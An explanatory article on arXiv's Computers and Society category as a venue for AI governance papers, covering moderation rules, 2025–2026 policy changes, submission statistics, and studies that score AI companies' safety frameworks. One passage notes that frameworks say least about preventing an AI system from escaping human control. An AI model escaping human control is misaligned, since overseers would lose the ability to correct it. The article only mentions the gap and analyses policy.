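# arXiv's Computers and Society category (cs.CY) as a preprint venue for AI governance

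## What the category covers and how papers are admitted

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online archive of research papers. It has run since 1991, and its main users are physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Most of its contents are preprints: papers that their authors make public before, or without, peer review, which is the assessment of a paper by independent specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. On 1 July 2026, according to arXiv's own *latest news*, the archive left Cornell University, its home for 25 years, and became an independent nonprofit. The Simons Foundation and member institutions are among its funders, and authors pay nothing to submit.

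arXiv sorts its papers into roughly 150 categories, each with a short code. The code cs.CY stands for Computers and Society, a category within the computer science section. Much of the new writing on AI governance appears there, meaning work on the laws, company policies and international arrangements by which people try to control how AI is built and used. Any claim that cs.CY is the main preprint venue for that subject has to start from what arXiv lets in, because several common kinds of policy writing are on its list of things it normally refuses.

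### The scope of cs.CY

The *Computer Science* page on arXiv describes cs.CY in one line, as covering the effects of computers on society, computer ethics, the law of computing, public policy on information technology, and education. The description does not include the words "artificial intelligence" or "governance", so a governance paper enters as policy, law or ethics. It appears in the same daily list as studies of how undergraduates learn to program.

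arXiv's category scheme doesn't require governance papers to go to cs.CY. A moderator who had served for more than two decades explains in *moderating principles* (2022) that each paper has a single primary category and may also have secondary ones. arXiv calls the secondary listings cross-lists. A paper on testing models for dangerous abilities could reasonably go to cs.AI (artificial intelligence) or to cs.LG (machine learning), whose scope includes robustness, explanation and fairness. If the danger is hacking, cs.CR (cryptography and security) would also be suitable. The little-known category cs.GL (general literature) includes predictions of future trends.

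arXiv announces a cross-listed paper in the mailings of both categories, so a subscriber to cs.CY also receives papers that belong first to some other category. This makes counting awkward. A count of primary papers alone misses governance work whose authors think of themselves as machine-learning researchers, while a count that includes cross-lists picks up technical papers whose authors added cs.CY because one section touches on social effects.

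### One paper's route through the system

Suppose two analysts at a think tank have written a forty-page paper comparing how five governments make AI companies report accidents. Neither has posted on arXiv before.

A new author must first register with arXiv. Under the rules in *Author Registration*, each person may hold only one account and must give a real, current affiliation; a false one can bring permanent suspension. An author who is new to a category also needs an endorsement from an established author. The endorser must have written a certain number of arXiv papers in the same broad area, all submitted between three months and five years earlier, and endorses by entering a six-character code that the new author sends. arXiv asks the endorser to know the author or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject area, but not to read it closely or confirm that it is correct.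 Since arXiv treats most of its large subject areas as single endorsement domains, a computer scientist who has never written about policy can probably endorse someone who writes only about policy. A think tank with few academic ties will have more trouble finding a willing endorser than an eligible one.

The submitter uploads the files, writes the title and abstract, and picks cs.CY as the primary category. She may also cross-list the paper in cs.AI. arXiv prefers source files in LaTeX, the typesetting system common in mathematics and computer science, but accepts PDFs from ordinary word processors. The submitter must also grant arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the work, as *Submission Guidelines* sets out.

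arXiv then screens submissions, partly with automated tools. A quality-assurance tool flags doubtful submissions and an algorithm looks for suspect AI-generated text, according to CERN Courier (2026), which interviewed arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. Staff check technical details, such as whether the references display properly and whether the PDF's text is machine-readable.

A volunteer moderator, normally a specialist with a doctorate or equivalent, looks at each paper before it appears. In *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv describes a typical day as ten papers in about ten minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. Scientific American reported a heavier load some years ago, of up to 30 papers a day for each of about 200 moderators.

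In that minute or so, the moderator checks whether the paper is on topic, has the form of scholarly work and is likely to be wanted by professional researchers. In *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv also lists the kinds of document it typically refuses, including opinion pieces, news items, information about political causes, proposals for future research, workshop summaries and very short work. This is a serious restriction for policy institutes, which most often produce four-page briefs and calls for legislation, though the forty-page comparison should pass.

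The moderator does not check the content in detail. If the analysts have misread one of the five statutes, nobody at arXiv is likely to notice. *moderating principles* says that there is "essentially no quality control" and that supplying it is not a preprint archive's job. That slightly understates arXiv's powers, since its moderation policy allows it to decline work that lacks originality or significance, or that contains falsified or plagiarised content. But a moderator with a minute per paper can use those powers only on the obvious cases. Readers can infer little more from a paper's presence in cs.CY than that it looked like research to someone qualified to judge.

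If all goes well, arXiv generally announces a paper submitted by 14:00 US Eastern time at 20:00. The paper receives its permanent identifier only when it is announced, as *Availability of submissions* explains. It is then part of the scholarly record. Its authors can post corrected versions, but arXiv will consider removing it only if they had no legal right to license it.

The moderator may instead decide that the paper belongs elsewhere and change its primary category or remove a cross-list. arXiv can also do this after announcing the paper, but it does not send a new notice to subscribers of the new category, so people who follow cs.CY through its mailings would not hear of a paper moved there late.

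A paper can also go on hold for a longer review. Most holds end within 48 hours, according to the help page *Why is my submission on Hold?*, but that now looks optimistic. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in October 2026 that good papers can wait "for days or weeks" because a small share of authors submit so many poor ones (Gault 2026, 404 Media). Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, without giving figures, that the rejection rate had risen and that the number of held papers had risen faster, with many of them ending in rejection.

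Submitters may appeal a rejection through arXiv's support portal, not by writing to the moderator. They have to send the paper again, describe its research content and explain how it fits the category they asked for. Separate appellate moderators decide, usually within two weeks, according to *Appealing a moderation decision*. In some cases arXiv will not hear the appeal until a journal has accepted the paper. The appeal decision is final and comes without detailed reasons. A section chair may review the procedure but will very rarely overturn a judgment about content.

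### Changes to the rules since October 2025

Within twelve months, arXiv tightened several of these steps. Every change except a rule about language was aimed at submission volume, AI-written text or both.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them and peer review was complete. A review paper (or survey) summarises existing research without reporting new results, while a position paper argues for a view or a course of action. Submitters must attach proof of acceptance and completed peer review. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that a paper without it is "likely to be rejected". arXiv said it was receiving a flood of submissions and that generative AI had made the problem worse, especially for papers without new results, which are now "fast and easy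 to write", in a passage reproduced in *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library. It also complained that many of the reviews were little more than annotated bibliographies.

arXiv maintained that this was not really a new rule. Review and position papers had never been on its list of accepted types, and moderators had let them through at their own discretion. The Decoder, which reported that point, also reported the qualification that matters most for cs.CY: ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology.

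This does not exempt the category. A study that measures how often companies publish safety tests goes through the normal queue, but an essay arguing that governments should license large models must first be accepted by a journal or conference, whatever its subject. Much governance writing mixes the two, with perhaps twenty pages of evidence followed by five of recommendations, and the moderator has to decide which kind of paper it is. Even the hypothetical comparison of five reporting laws is at some risk, since a hurried moderator might mistake it for a survey.

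In February 2026, arXiv began requiring a full English version of any paper written in another language. When it announced the rule in November 2025, one reason it gave was wider access, since English is the common language of science. According to Slator, a site covering the translation industry, arXiv accepts machine translation if the result is "faithful to the original paper". An institute writing in Portuguese or Chinese therefore has a small extra step.

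Until 21 January, an email address at a university or research institution was enough to let a first-time author submit. Newcomers now need a personal endorsement from an established arXiv author in the field, while people who have already posted in the same section do not. The change was meant to hold back fraudulent and AI-generated submissions. This is consistent with what arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, had told Singh (2025), a researcher at Data & Society: rejection rates had been climbing since 2023, and the surge came mainly from new submitters. The change affected think tanks without university addresses less than university departments, because their researchers had been less able to rely on an email address in the first place.

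arXiv permits authors to use AI tools but holds them responsible for everything that appears under their names. In May 2026, Dietterich announced on X that authors would be banned for a year if their paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. His examples, as 404 Media reported them, included references to works that do not exist and leftover remarks from the model to its user. He said such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". One offence is enough for a ban, though a section chair must confirm it and the author can appeal, according to The Next Web.

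Sigurðsson described the measure to CERN Courier as enforcement of existing standards. After the year, an author may ask for reinstatement, and in some cases arXiv will require peer-reviewed papers, typically three, before it lifts the restriction. All co-authors normally share responsibility, so one analyst's careless bibliography could get a colleague who never touched it banned. It is uncertain how often this will happen. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

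Since 1 October 2026, each submitter may send in no more than two new papers per calendar month and have no more than three active at once ("active" seems to mean still in the queue). The limit applies to every category. Monthly submissions had by then doubled in two years. Boboris (2026) gives arXiv's reasoning in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*: writing a paper used to take long enough that few people submitted very many, and moderators could deal with those few one by one, but AI has removed that natural limit. She calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

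A rejected paper still uses up one of the two places, and the older cap of three active submissions dates from 2024, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' spare time, rather than the pace of research, now determines how much science enters the record each month. Her objection is fair for prolific authors who do careful work. arXiv would answer that volunteers' time was already the constraint, and that a small proportion of authors were taking a disproportionate share of it.

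### A think tank with one account

Before October 2026, arXiv's rules were against an organisation posting all its papers through one login, such as a communications officer's. arXiv expects authors to submit their own work. *Third party submission* lists exceptions for trusted proxies, such as the French archive HAL, recognised journals and conference management systems, none of which resembles a press office.

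If the account instead belongs to a research director who co-authored every paper, she can post at most two a month, or 24 a year, minus any rejections. If her team finishes five papers in October, ahead of a summit, she can submit two that month, two in November and the last in December. If she tried to send two on 31 October and two on 1 November, the fourth would have to wait until one of the others had cleared the queue.

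The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone on the author list, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. Four staff members with their own accounts could submit eight papers a month between them. Each would need an endorsement, which the director may be able to give if she has posted enough papers. Opening extra accounts in her own name would break the rules.

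Revisions have a separate limit of one a week, which begins only after a paper's fifth version, so a team can keep updating a running comparison of company policies. The October rule mainly constrains people who work alone and publish often.

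## How much the category has grown and what the position-paper rule did

arXiv publishes a monthly list of titles and authors for each category. The cs.CY list for September 2016, *Computers and Society* (2016), has 99 entries, and the list for January 2026, *Computers and Society* (2026), has 465. The table also gives counts for eight other complete months. The June 2025 figure is a minimum, because arXiv may have added entries after the count.

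| Month | Entries in the cs.CY list |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 99 |
| August 2021 | 226 |
| September 2021 | 174 |
| June 2022 | 206 |
| December 2023 | 260 |
| May 2024 | 293 |
| June 2024 | 305 |
| June 2025 | at least 437 |
| November 2025 | 412 |
| January 2026 | 465 |

Monthly counts vary too much for comparisons between neighbouring months to mean much. The count fell by 23% between August and September 2021, for example. Comparing the same month across years is safer, and the June count more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

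These totals include both primary papers and cross-lists. Between September 2021 and December 2023, the monthly count of primary papers rose by two thirds, from 72 to 120, while cross-lists rose by 37%, from 102 to 140. Machine-learning researchers adding cs.CY as a second label was therefore not the only reason the category grew over that period.

arXiv numbers all its new papers in one sequence each month, which allows a rough check for later months. The fiftieth primary cs.CY paper was number 11,023 in September 2021, 7,789 in December 2023 and 5,826 in January 2026. So the category's share of new papers rose from about one in 220 to one in 156 and then to one in 117. These figures cover only the early part of each month, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratios, but the increase is clear enough.

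arXiv as a whole received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In the first eight of those years the archive doubled and cs.CY roughly tripled. The archive then doubled again in only two years, and it is uncertain whether cs.CY kept up after January 2026. It remains a small part of its section. The December 2025 list for all of *Computer Science* has 12,036 entries, and the cs.CY lists for the months on either side amount to between 3% and 4% of that.

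### More authors, with steady output

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, examined where the growth in computer science papers came from between 2010 and 2025. They divided each paper equally among its authors, so that a paper by four people gives each of them a quarter of a paper. The number of papers in a year is then exactly the number of active authors multiplied by the average author's output:

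papers = authors × papers per author

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each factor has a definite share of the growth. If the number of authors doubles and average output stays the same, the increase in authors accounts for all of the growth.

Nearly all the growth came from an increase in the number of authors. In the AI-related categories, this increase accounted for 102.7% of the growth, a figure above 100% because average output per author fell slightly. The share was 97.4% when each paper was credited only to its first author. The pattern continued after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

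Output rose unevenly among researchers who published in both 2021 and 2025, but the average stayed steady because many newcomers had small shares of papers. Most newcomers to arXiv's computer science section had already published elsewhere.

cs.CY is too small to have had much influence on these figures, so its own growth could have a different cause. If it does follow the pattern, the limit of two papers a month that arXiv introduced in October 2026 was aimed at something other than the main source of growth up to 2025. That doesn't make the limit a mistake. The data stop in 2025, before some of the steepest growth in submissions may have happened. The arXiv figures also leave out rejected papers, so a person who submits thirty poor papers there and has every one rejected does not appear in them at all. The study does count rejected submissions to one machine-learning conference, ICLR, and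 there too the growth came from authors.

### Fifty papers from January 2026

The first 50 entries of the January 2026 list give some idea of how much of cs.CY is about AI governance. For this count, a paper belongs to AI law or governance if its title or its authors' comment concerns a law, policy, standard or institution meant to control AI, or the legal status of AI. It belongs to education if it concerns teaching, learning or student assessment.

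By those criteria, 12 papers are about AI law or governance and nine are about education. The 12 include a memo on the future of the international AI summits, a study of whether AI providers are criminally liable when users generate child sexual abuse material, a comparison of how the US, the EU and China treat AI as a security matter, and a proposed standard for telling AI agents what they may do on a website. Seven more are borderline, including a paper on AI for prioritising prosecutors' cases in Mexico and a privacy audit of smart speakers. Counting these would bring the governance total to 19. The education total would rise to 11 if it included two surveys of university students, one about search tools and one about privacy. Most of the rest have little to do with either subject, ranging from disagreements among Reddit moderators to Islamic rules on online shopping.

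Eight of the 50 papers are listed in their comments as accepted by a journal or conference. The comments on several others mention only a workshop, a panel or a submission still under review. Of the 12 governance papers, only the one on criminal liability is listed as accepted. Authors can leave the comment field blank, so the true number could be higher. The summit paper, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has the comment "Policy memo, 39 pages". arXiv posted it more than two months after announcing that position papers needed prior acceptance. Either the moderator did not consider a policy memo a position paper, or the authors had sent in proof of acceptance without mentioning it in the comment.

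The 50 papers are not a random sample because they are consecutive submissions from the start of one month, just after the holidays. Authors also tend to post in batches, and at least five pairs of these papers share an author. arXiv places cross-lists at the end of each list, so governance papers whose primary category is cs.AI or cs.LG could not appear in the sample. Even in a random sample, 12 out of 50 would be compatible with a share of about 12% to 36% of the category. The sample suggests that AI governance is a substantial minority of cs.CY, probably comparable in size to education, but it can't support a finer ranking.

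### The forecast that half the category would go

arXiv published no figures when it announced the rule on review and position papers. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, set out to supply some. They asked how many papers the rule would catch, and whether reviews really contain more AI-written text than other papers.

They first built a classifier to separate review and position papers from all others. They took 200 computer science papers, half containing words such as "survey" or "overview" and half containing words such as "experimental" or "dataset". Working independently, they each labelled all the papers using the titles and abstracts, and they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They used 60 of the papers to choose among four language models and the other 140 to test the one they chose,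 Google's Gemma 2. In the test, 92.9% of the papers the model classified as reviews were reviews, and it found 91.2% of all the reviews.

Working from abstracts seems to match arXiv's practice. A contact inside arXiv said that the first filter for these papers also uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then makes the final decision.

They then ran the classifier on 138,244 papers posted between 2020 and 2025 in the ten most common computer science categories. It classified 49.2% of cs.CY papers as review or position papers. Software engineering came next with 23.4%, and computer vision was last with 2.4%. They warned that arXiv's rule could cut cs.CY by about half. When they grouped the papers by topic instead, using labels from the scholarly database OpenAlex, "safety research" had the highest share at 59.7%, compared with 33.8% for education. OpenAlex's safety label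 does not necessarily mean AI safety, and its "health informatics" label turned out to cover many papers about education.

For the second question, they used two detectors. Alpha estimates the share of AI-written papers in a group from the adjectives they use. It wrongly estimated that 13.1% of reviews from 2020 to 2022, before such text was common, were AI-written, so they corrected its later estimates for this error. Pangram, a commercial tool, judges papers one at a time and wrongly flagged none in the same check.

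Both detectors found a higher rate of AI text in reviews than in other papers, as arXiv had said. For 2025, Alpha's estimates were 28.2% of reviews and 18.9% of other papers, and Pangram's were 43.3% and 23.3%. But other papers outnumbered reviews by nearly 12 to one, so most of the AI-written papers were not reviews. Using Pangram, Elazar and Antoniak estimated that 4,783 reviews and 26,801 other papers from 2025 were AI-written.

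Those totals do not match the published percentages. arXiv posted an estimated 12,133 computer science reviews in 2025, and 43.3% of that is 5,254. The same calculation for the 141,775 other papers gives 33,034. The published totals imply rates of 39.4% and 18.9%. The discrepancy does not affect the argument, since the ratio of other papers to reviews is 5.6 to one with the published totals and 6.3 to one with the recalculated ones.

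"AI-written" is also a loose description. Pangram flagged the full text of only 57.9% of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged. Some authors had presumably used a model for the abstract and written most of the paper themselves.

The 49.2% figure matters more for AI governance, but I think it is less reliable than it looks. The sample contains only 590 cs.CY papers for 2023, or about 49 a month, while December 2023 alone had 120 primary papers. The study's cap of 500 papers a month can't explain the gap. Fewer than half of those 120 papers list cs.CY as their only category, so a sample restricted to such papers would be much closer to the study's size, but the study doesn't mention such a restriction.

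If the sample left out papers with a second category, 49.2% may be a fair estimate for law and policy writing but too high for cs.CY as a whole. In the January 2026 run of 50 papers, 25 have no second category, and those 25 include nine of the 12 governance papers. Papers with a second category are more often about tutoring software, datasets or bias tests.

Another problem is that the classifier's error rate on cs.CY is unknown, because nobody tested it on that category separately. The 200 hand-labelled papers came from all of computer science, and many were easy to classify because of their keywords. The classifier's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged four of the 83 non-reviews in the test set, or about 5%. It flagged only 2.4% of all computer vision papers, correctly or not, so its error rate must vary between fields.

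Papers that are hard to classify are probably common in cs.CY. Only about four of the 120 primary titles from December 2023 mention a literature or scoping review, so most of the papers the classifier flagged must have argued or synthesised without saying so in the title. A legal article on who is liable for an AI system's output contains no experiment, yet a lawyer would call it original research. Elazar and Antoniak acknowledge this difficulty and say they deliberately took a typical computer scientist's view of what a review is because moderators probably do the same.

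Finally, some papers in the review and position class would already have the acceptance that the rule requires, and others would appear later, so the permanent loss should be smaller than half even if the classifier is perfect.

### The listings after October 2025

cs.CY did not halve. It had 412 entries in November 2025 and 465 in January 2026, against at least 437 in June 2025. Cross-lists soften this comparison, because many of them come from categories with few position papers. If the rule had removed half the primary papers and no cross-lists, and the mix was the same as in December 2023, the June total would have dropped to about 340. Both later months are well above that.

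This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but it does not show that the rule had no effect. arXiv does not publish its rejections, and Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submitted papers but did not get it. Submissions were also rising quickly. If cs.CY had kept growing at its pace between June 2024 and June 2025, it would have had about 540 entries in January 2026, but the actual figure was 14% lower. That gap could reflect papers lost to the rule, or it could be noise, since it is smaller than the drop between two neighbouring months in 2021.

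Moderators and the classifier may also differ on which papers the rule covers. Moderators could always refuse such papers, so some of the effect may predate October 2025, and they seem to have kept accepting some since then. The first 50 entries for February 2026 include a "systematic literature review" of automated feedback in programming courses, with no declared acceptance by a journal or conference. Authors can adapt too, by recasting an argument as a case study or adding a small dataset.

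The lists also include old papers that were only recently posted. Two of the first 50 entries for November 2025 are papers that the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius published in journals in 2017, one of them with co-authors. One of the two is a literature review, which the rule permits because a journal had already accepted it. Old papers like these can keep the total up while new position papers disappear.

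### Who bears the cost

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rule would most burden young authors and people who write about governance. The classifier results support his point about governance, subject to the reservations above. Evidence on age is thin. Elazar and Antoniak compared how often Pangram flagged abstracts by junior and senior authors (11% and 7%), but that doesn't show who writes position papers. Their author data were also poor, as a check of 20 author profiles found errors in nine.

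Researchers can still post a position paper if a computer science conference has accepted it. One November 2025 entry, which has "Position Paper" in its title, discusses whether AI innovation that violates fundamental rights counts as innovation. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted it for its position-paper track. An analyst at a policy institute who needs to publish before a parliamentary vote may not have the contacts or the months needed to get a paper accepted at a conference.

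arXiv's best defence is the workload. Thomas Dietterich's complaint that a few authors clog the queue applies to reviews as much as to anything else. Elazar and Antoniak reply that reviews were only 7.9% of the computer science papers posted in 2025, so refusing them saves moderators little time. But that is a share of the papers that got through. If moderators were already turning away large numbers of machine-made surveys, the burden would be real and would not show in any public count. arXiv could settle the point by publishing its rejections by category and type of paper.

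## What the papers have found about AI companies' safety frameworks

Some governance papers report new data, so arXiv's rule on position papers should not apply to them. In one kind, researchers collect, compare and score what AI companies have published about safety. These papers could go in either cs.CY or cs.AI.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests its most capable models for and what it will do at set levels of risk. For instance, a company might promise to tighten security and add safeguards before release if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many leading companies agreed to publish frameworks. Later that year, when only four companies had one, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria in *A Grading Rubric for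 AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), but they did not grade any companies' frameworks.

### Turning a company's wording into a score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria. All six authors did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management.

The researchers scored only the frameworks and left out research papers and model cards (the technical summaries that companies publish with new models). They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Including the other documents would also have favored large companies, which publish far more. As a result, six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul but not published one, including Mistral, have no score. Cohere, which published a thin framework, came last.

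They then took their criteria from an earlier proposal, co-written by three of them, for applying risk management from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing risk, and governance (who decides and who checks).

For each company and criterion, the researchers picked out the relevant passages, gave one of seven marks between 0% and 100%, and wrote down their reasons. Wording such as "we may consider" receives a lower mark than "we will". One researcher marked the first three groups of criteria and another marked governance, then two more reviewed everything. This is weaker than having two people mark every passage independently, and the researchers don't report how often they initially disagreed. They publish their reasons and quotations, so readers can redo any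 mark.

For example, one criterion covers how often a company repeats its tests. For full marks, a company must commit to retesting both at fixed intervals and after a set increase in the computing power used for training, and must justify the choice. Anthropic scored 100%. In version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025, it promised a full assessment when a model has "4× or more in Effective Compute" (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods) or when six months of other improvements have accumulated. Amazon scored 0% with a statement that it evaluates models "on an ongoing basis, including during training and prior to deployment".

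Both marks are open to argument. On the study's scale, 0% means that a company has not mentioned the subject, yet Amazon also promised to retest deployed models before major updates. Google DeepMind, which likewise named no interval, got 10%. Anthropic's mark looks generous, since the published reasons for it include no justification for the six-month interval, which Anthropic had lengthened from three months. Naver, a South Korean company, promised tests every three months and scored 90%. The criterion rewards companies for stating an interval, however long it is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that they check whether a company describes a process but can't tell whether the process is good.

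This criterion carries a quarter of the weight of its subgroup, which makes up 40% of a larger one, which is half of the risk-reduction group, which is a quarter of the total:

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

Scoring 100% instead of 0% therefore adds 1.25 points to the overall score. That is small, but Anthropic finished only about a point ahead of OpenAI, which scored 0% here.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

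Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The paper deliberately compared a young industry with ones that have had decades to develop their methods, so the scores are not like exam marks. The individual gaps are more informative than the totals. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none stated the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before the company would stop. Seven companies did not mention internal audits.

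Companies were most specific about computer security, where Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages of detail on encryption and access controls. They were least specific about preventing an AI system from escaping human control, where the median score was 6%. This is unsurprising, since cybersecurity has established standards and nobody yet knows how to reliably keep an AI system under human control.

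A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that much stronger frameworks are feasible. The argument is reasonable for governance, where a company can appoint a risk officer. But 54% is less convincing as a target for the leading developers, because 16 of the 65 top marks went to companies outside the leading five. Stelling and colleagues recognise that a promise may be easier to make when a company's models are unlikely to trigger it.

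Later papers look more closely at the levels of danger at which companies promise to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most frameworks cover similar risks, such as weapons and hacking, but differ in how they define these levels and in what companies would do when a model reaches them. Some companies say they might delete a dangerous model, while others say only that they would pause its development.

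Several companies also measure danger relative to other AI systems. Anthropic wrote that if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) objects that such comparisons can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, no single release looks like a large step, even though the total danger keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, responds that a fixed limit penalises a careful developer while careless ones carry on. That is true, but it supports a common limit, which companies did not have as of July 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes their limits as ad hoc and poorly justified, and proposes a procedure for comparing them across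 companies, though it does not present its own calibrations as final.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analyzed the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework clause by clause, without scoring it. They work mainly at universities in Australia and the United States and declare no funding. Earlier papers had mostly covered the first version, from 2023. For each clause, they assessed whether it requires OpenAI's leaders to do something, only requests it, or leaves the decision to them. They also compared the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk compiled at MIT. OpenAI committed to evaluating parts of three of these and to researching three more.

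Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's framework guarantees nothing. Their best evidence is a clause that lets OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results. Stelling and colleagues read the same clause and still gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee. They counted the clause only under a separate criterion, whether anyone can challenge management, on which OpenAI scored 50%. Scoring one arrangement under several criteria lets a company keep most of its credit despite an escape clause. Coggins and colleagues' reading is more useful for judging whether OpenAI has bound itself.

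They sometimes overstate their case. They argue that the framework cannot demand anything, partly because it is only a PDF file. By that standard, no voluntary policy could demand anything, and California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. They also say that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm. OpenAI had removed the low and medium levels from its framework because it did not use them in practice. This permits such releases but hardly encourages them. Their statement that the chief executive co-leads the board's safety committee relies on a 2024 announcement and may have been out of date when they published.

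### Whether companies keep their word

A company can ignore a framework that scored well, or take more care than a low-scoring one describes. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing its test results but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring companies' conduct. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 onwards, on matters such as outside testing, watermarking and sharing information about risks. The scoring used 30 yes-or-no indicators, most of them close to the commitments' original wording, and relied on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

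Two of the authors scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480, or 75.6%, before the whole group settled the rest. They call this substantial agreement, but at these rates chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.5, compared with Elazar and Antoniak's 0.85. The authors blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as one asking companies to protect children. Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, although the authors note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

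The study's average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) depends heavily on how the data firm Palantir is scored. The abstract gives the average as 17%, but the results table gives 23%. The table gives Palantir full marks on all three security indicators, while the text lists it among the companies with 0%. With a score of zero for Palantir, the table's average would be 17%.

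Some companies have published their own accounts of how they kept these promises, and Wang and colleagues rejected parts of those accounts. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for this because they counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that it covers the company's AI systems. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Stelling and colleagues describe sending companies their scores for comment before publication, which would have been an easy way to catch mistakes.

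Even this study measures only what companies disclose. Seven of the eight promises did not require them to publish anything, so a company that secured its models well but didn't disclose how would score zero. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies do. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but they would presumably have reported this anyway to sell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety claims using confidential information. This would answer questions that can't be answered from public documents, but the public would have to rely on auditors whose evidence it can't see.

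### How far the rankings agree

Stelling and colleagues scored written policies and Wang and colleagues scored disclosed conduct, so only the order of the companies is comparable.

| Company | Safety framework | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | not scored |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the second study) | 20% | 77% |
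| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | not scored |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | not scored |
| Naver | 10% | not scored |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two studies' rankings of the eight companies they both cover have a rank correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both lists, and NVIDIA and Cohere are at the bottom of both. The broad grouping seems fairly robust, though the correlation isn't strong evidence with only eight companies, and companies that write a lot about safety score higher in both studies.

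The companies in the middle rank differently across assessments. Meta is third of the eight on its framework but ties for fifth on the White House commitments. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues score Meta above Google DeepMind, which they attribute to Meta's more explicit descriptions of how a disaster might happen and to Google DeepMind's frequent use of "may". But Meta leads by less than one point. Raising Google DeepMind's mark on one of the most heavily weighted criteria from 50% to 75% would add 1.25 points, enough to reverse the order.

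Weighting also affects the results in the other study. Google leads Microsoft by 77% to 73% if all 30 indicators count equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% if the eight commitments count equally.

The studies also differ in how they score items that don't apply to a company, though both give zero when a company says nothing about an item that does. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no audio or image models, reasoning that they had nothing to watermark. Eight of the 16 companies fell into this group, and their full marks helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%, the highest of all. Leaving the item out for those eight would have been fairer.

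The ranking of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, calls for more caution than the others. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, then ranked it third using criteria that SaferAI staff had helped devise. The authors disclose this. Third place is therefore weak evidence that G42 manages risk better than Google or Microsoft, even if SaferAI did not mark it leniently, because a company advised by people who know the criteria would tend to meet them.

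### Frameworks that changed after scoring

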